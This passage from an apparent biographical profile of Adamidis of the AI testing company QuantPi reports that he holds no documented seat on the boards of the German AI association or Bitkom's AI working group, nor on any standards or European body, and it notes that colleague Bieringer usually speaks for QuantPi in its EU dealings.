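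Adamidis has no documented personal office in an industry association. The KI Bundesverband, the German AI association, has more than 590 member companies and elected a new board in November 2025 for a term that runs to 2028. The board's five members are Rasmus Rothe, Robert Kilian, Andreas Blattmann, Philipp Müller and Annika von Mutius (KI Bundesverband, 2025). Adamidis is not on the board, but Kilian, who also founded an AI testing company, is.

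He is also not on the board of the AI working group at Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. As of August 2026, the group's page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists eight board members, from companies including SAP, BMW, Bosch and Microsoft. His biographies at dfv Euro Finance, Built In and The Org list no seat on a standards committee, for example at the German standards institute DIN, which would be especially relevant to his work. No post at a European body is documented either.

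QuantPi's activities, such as sponsoring an HPE event, are separate from Adamidis's public roles, and the company may belong to associations in which he holds no post. Bieringer usually speaks for QuantPi in its dealings with the EU, as in CORDIS's *Innovating responsibly in an AI-driven era*.
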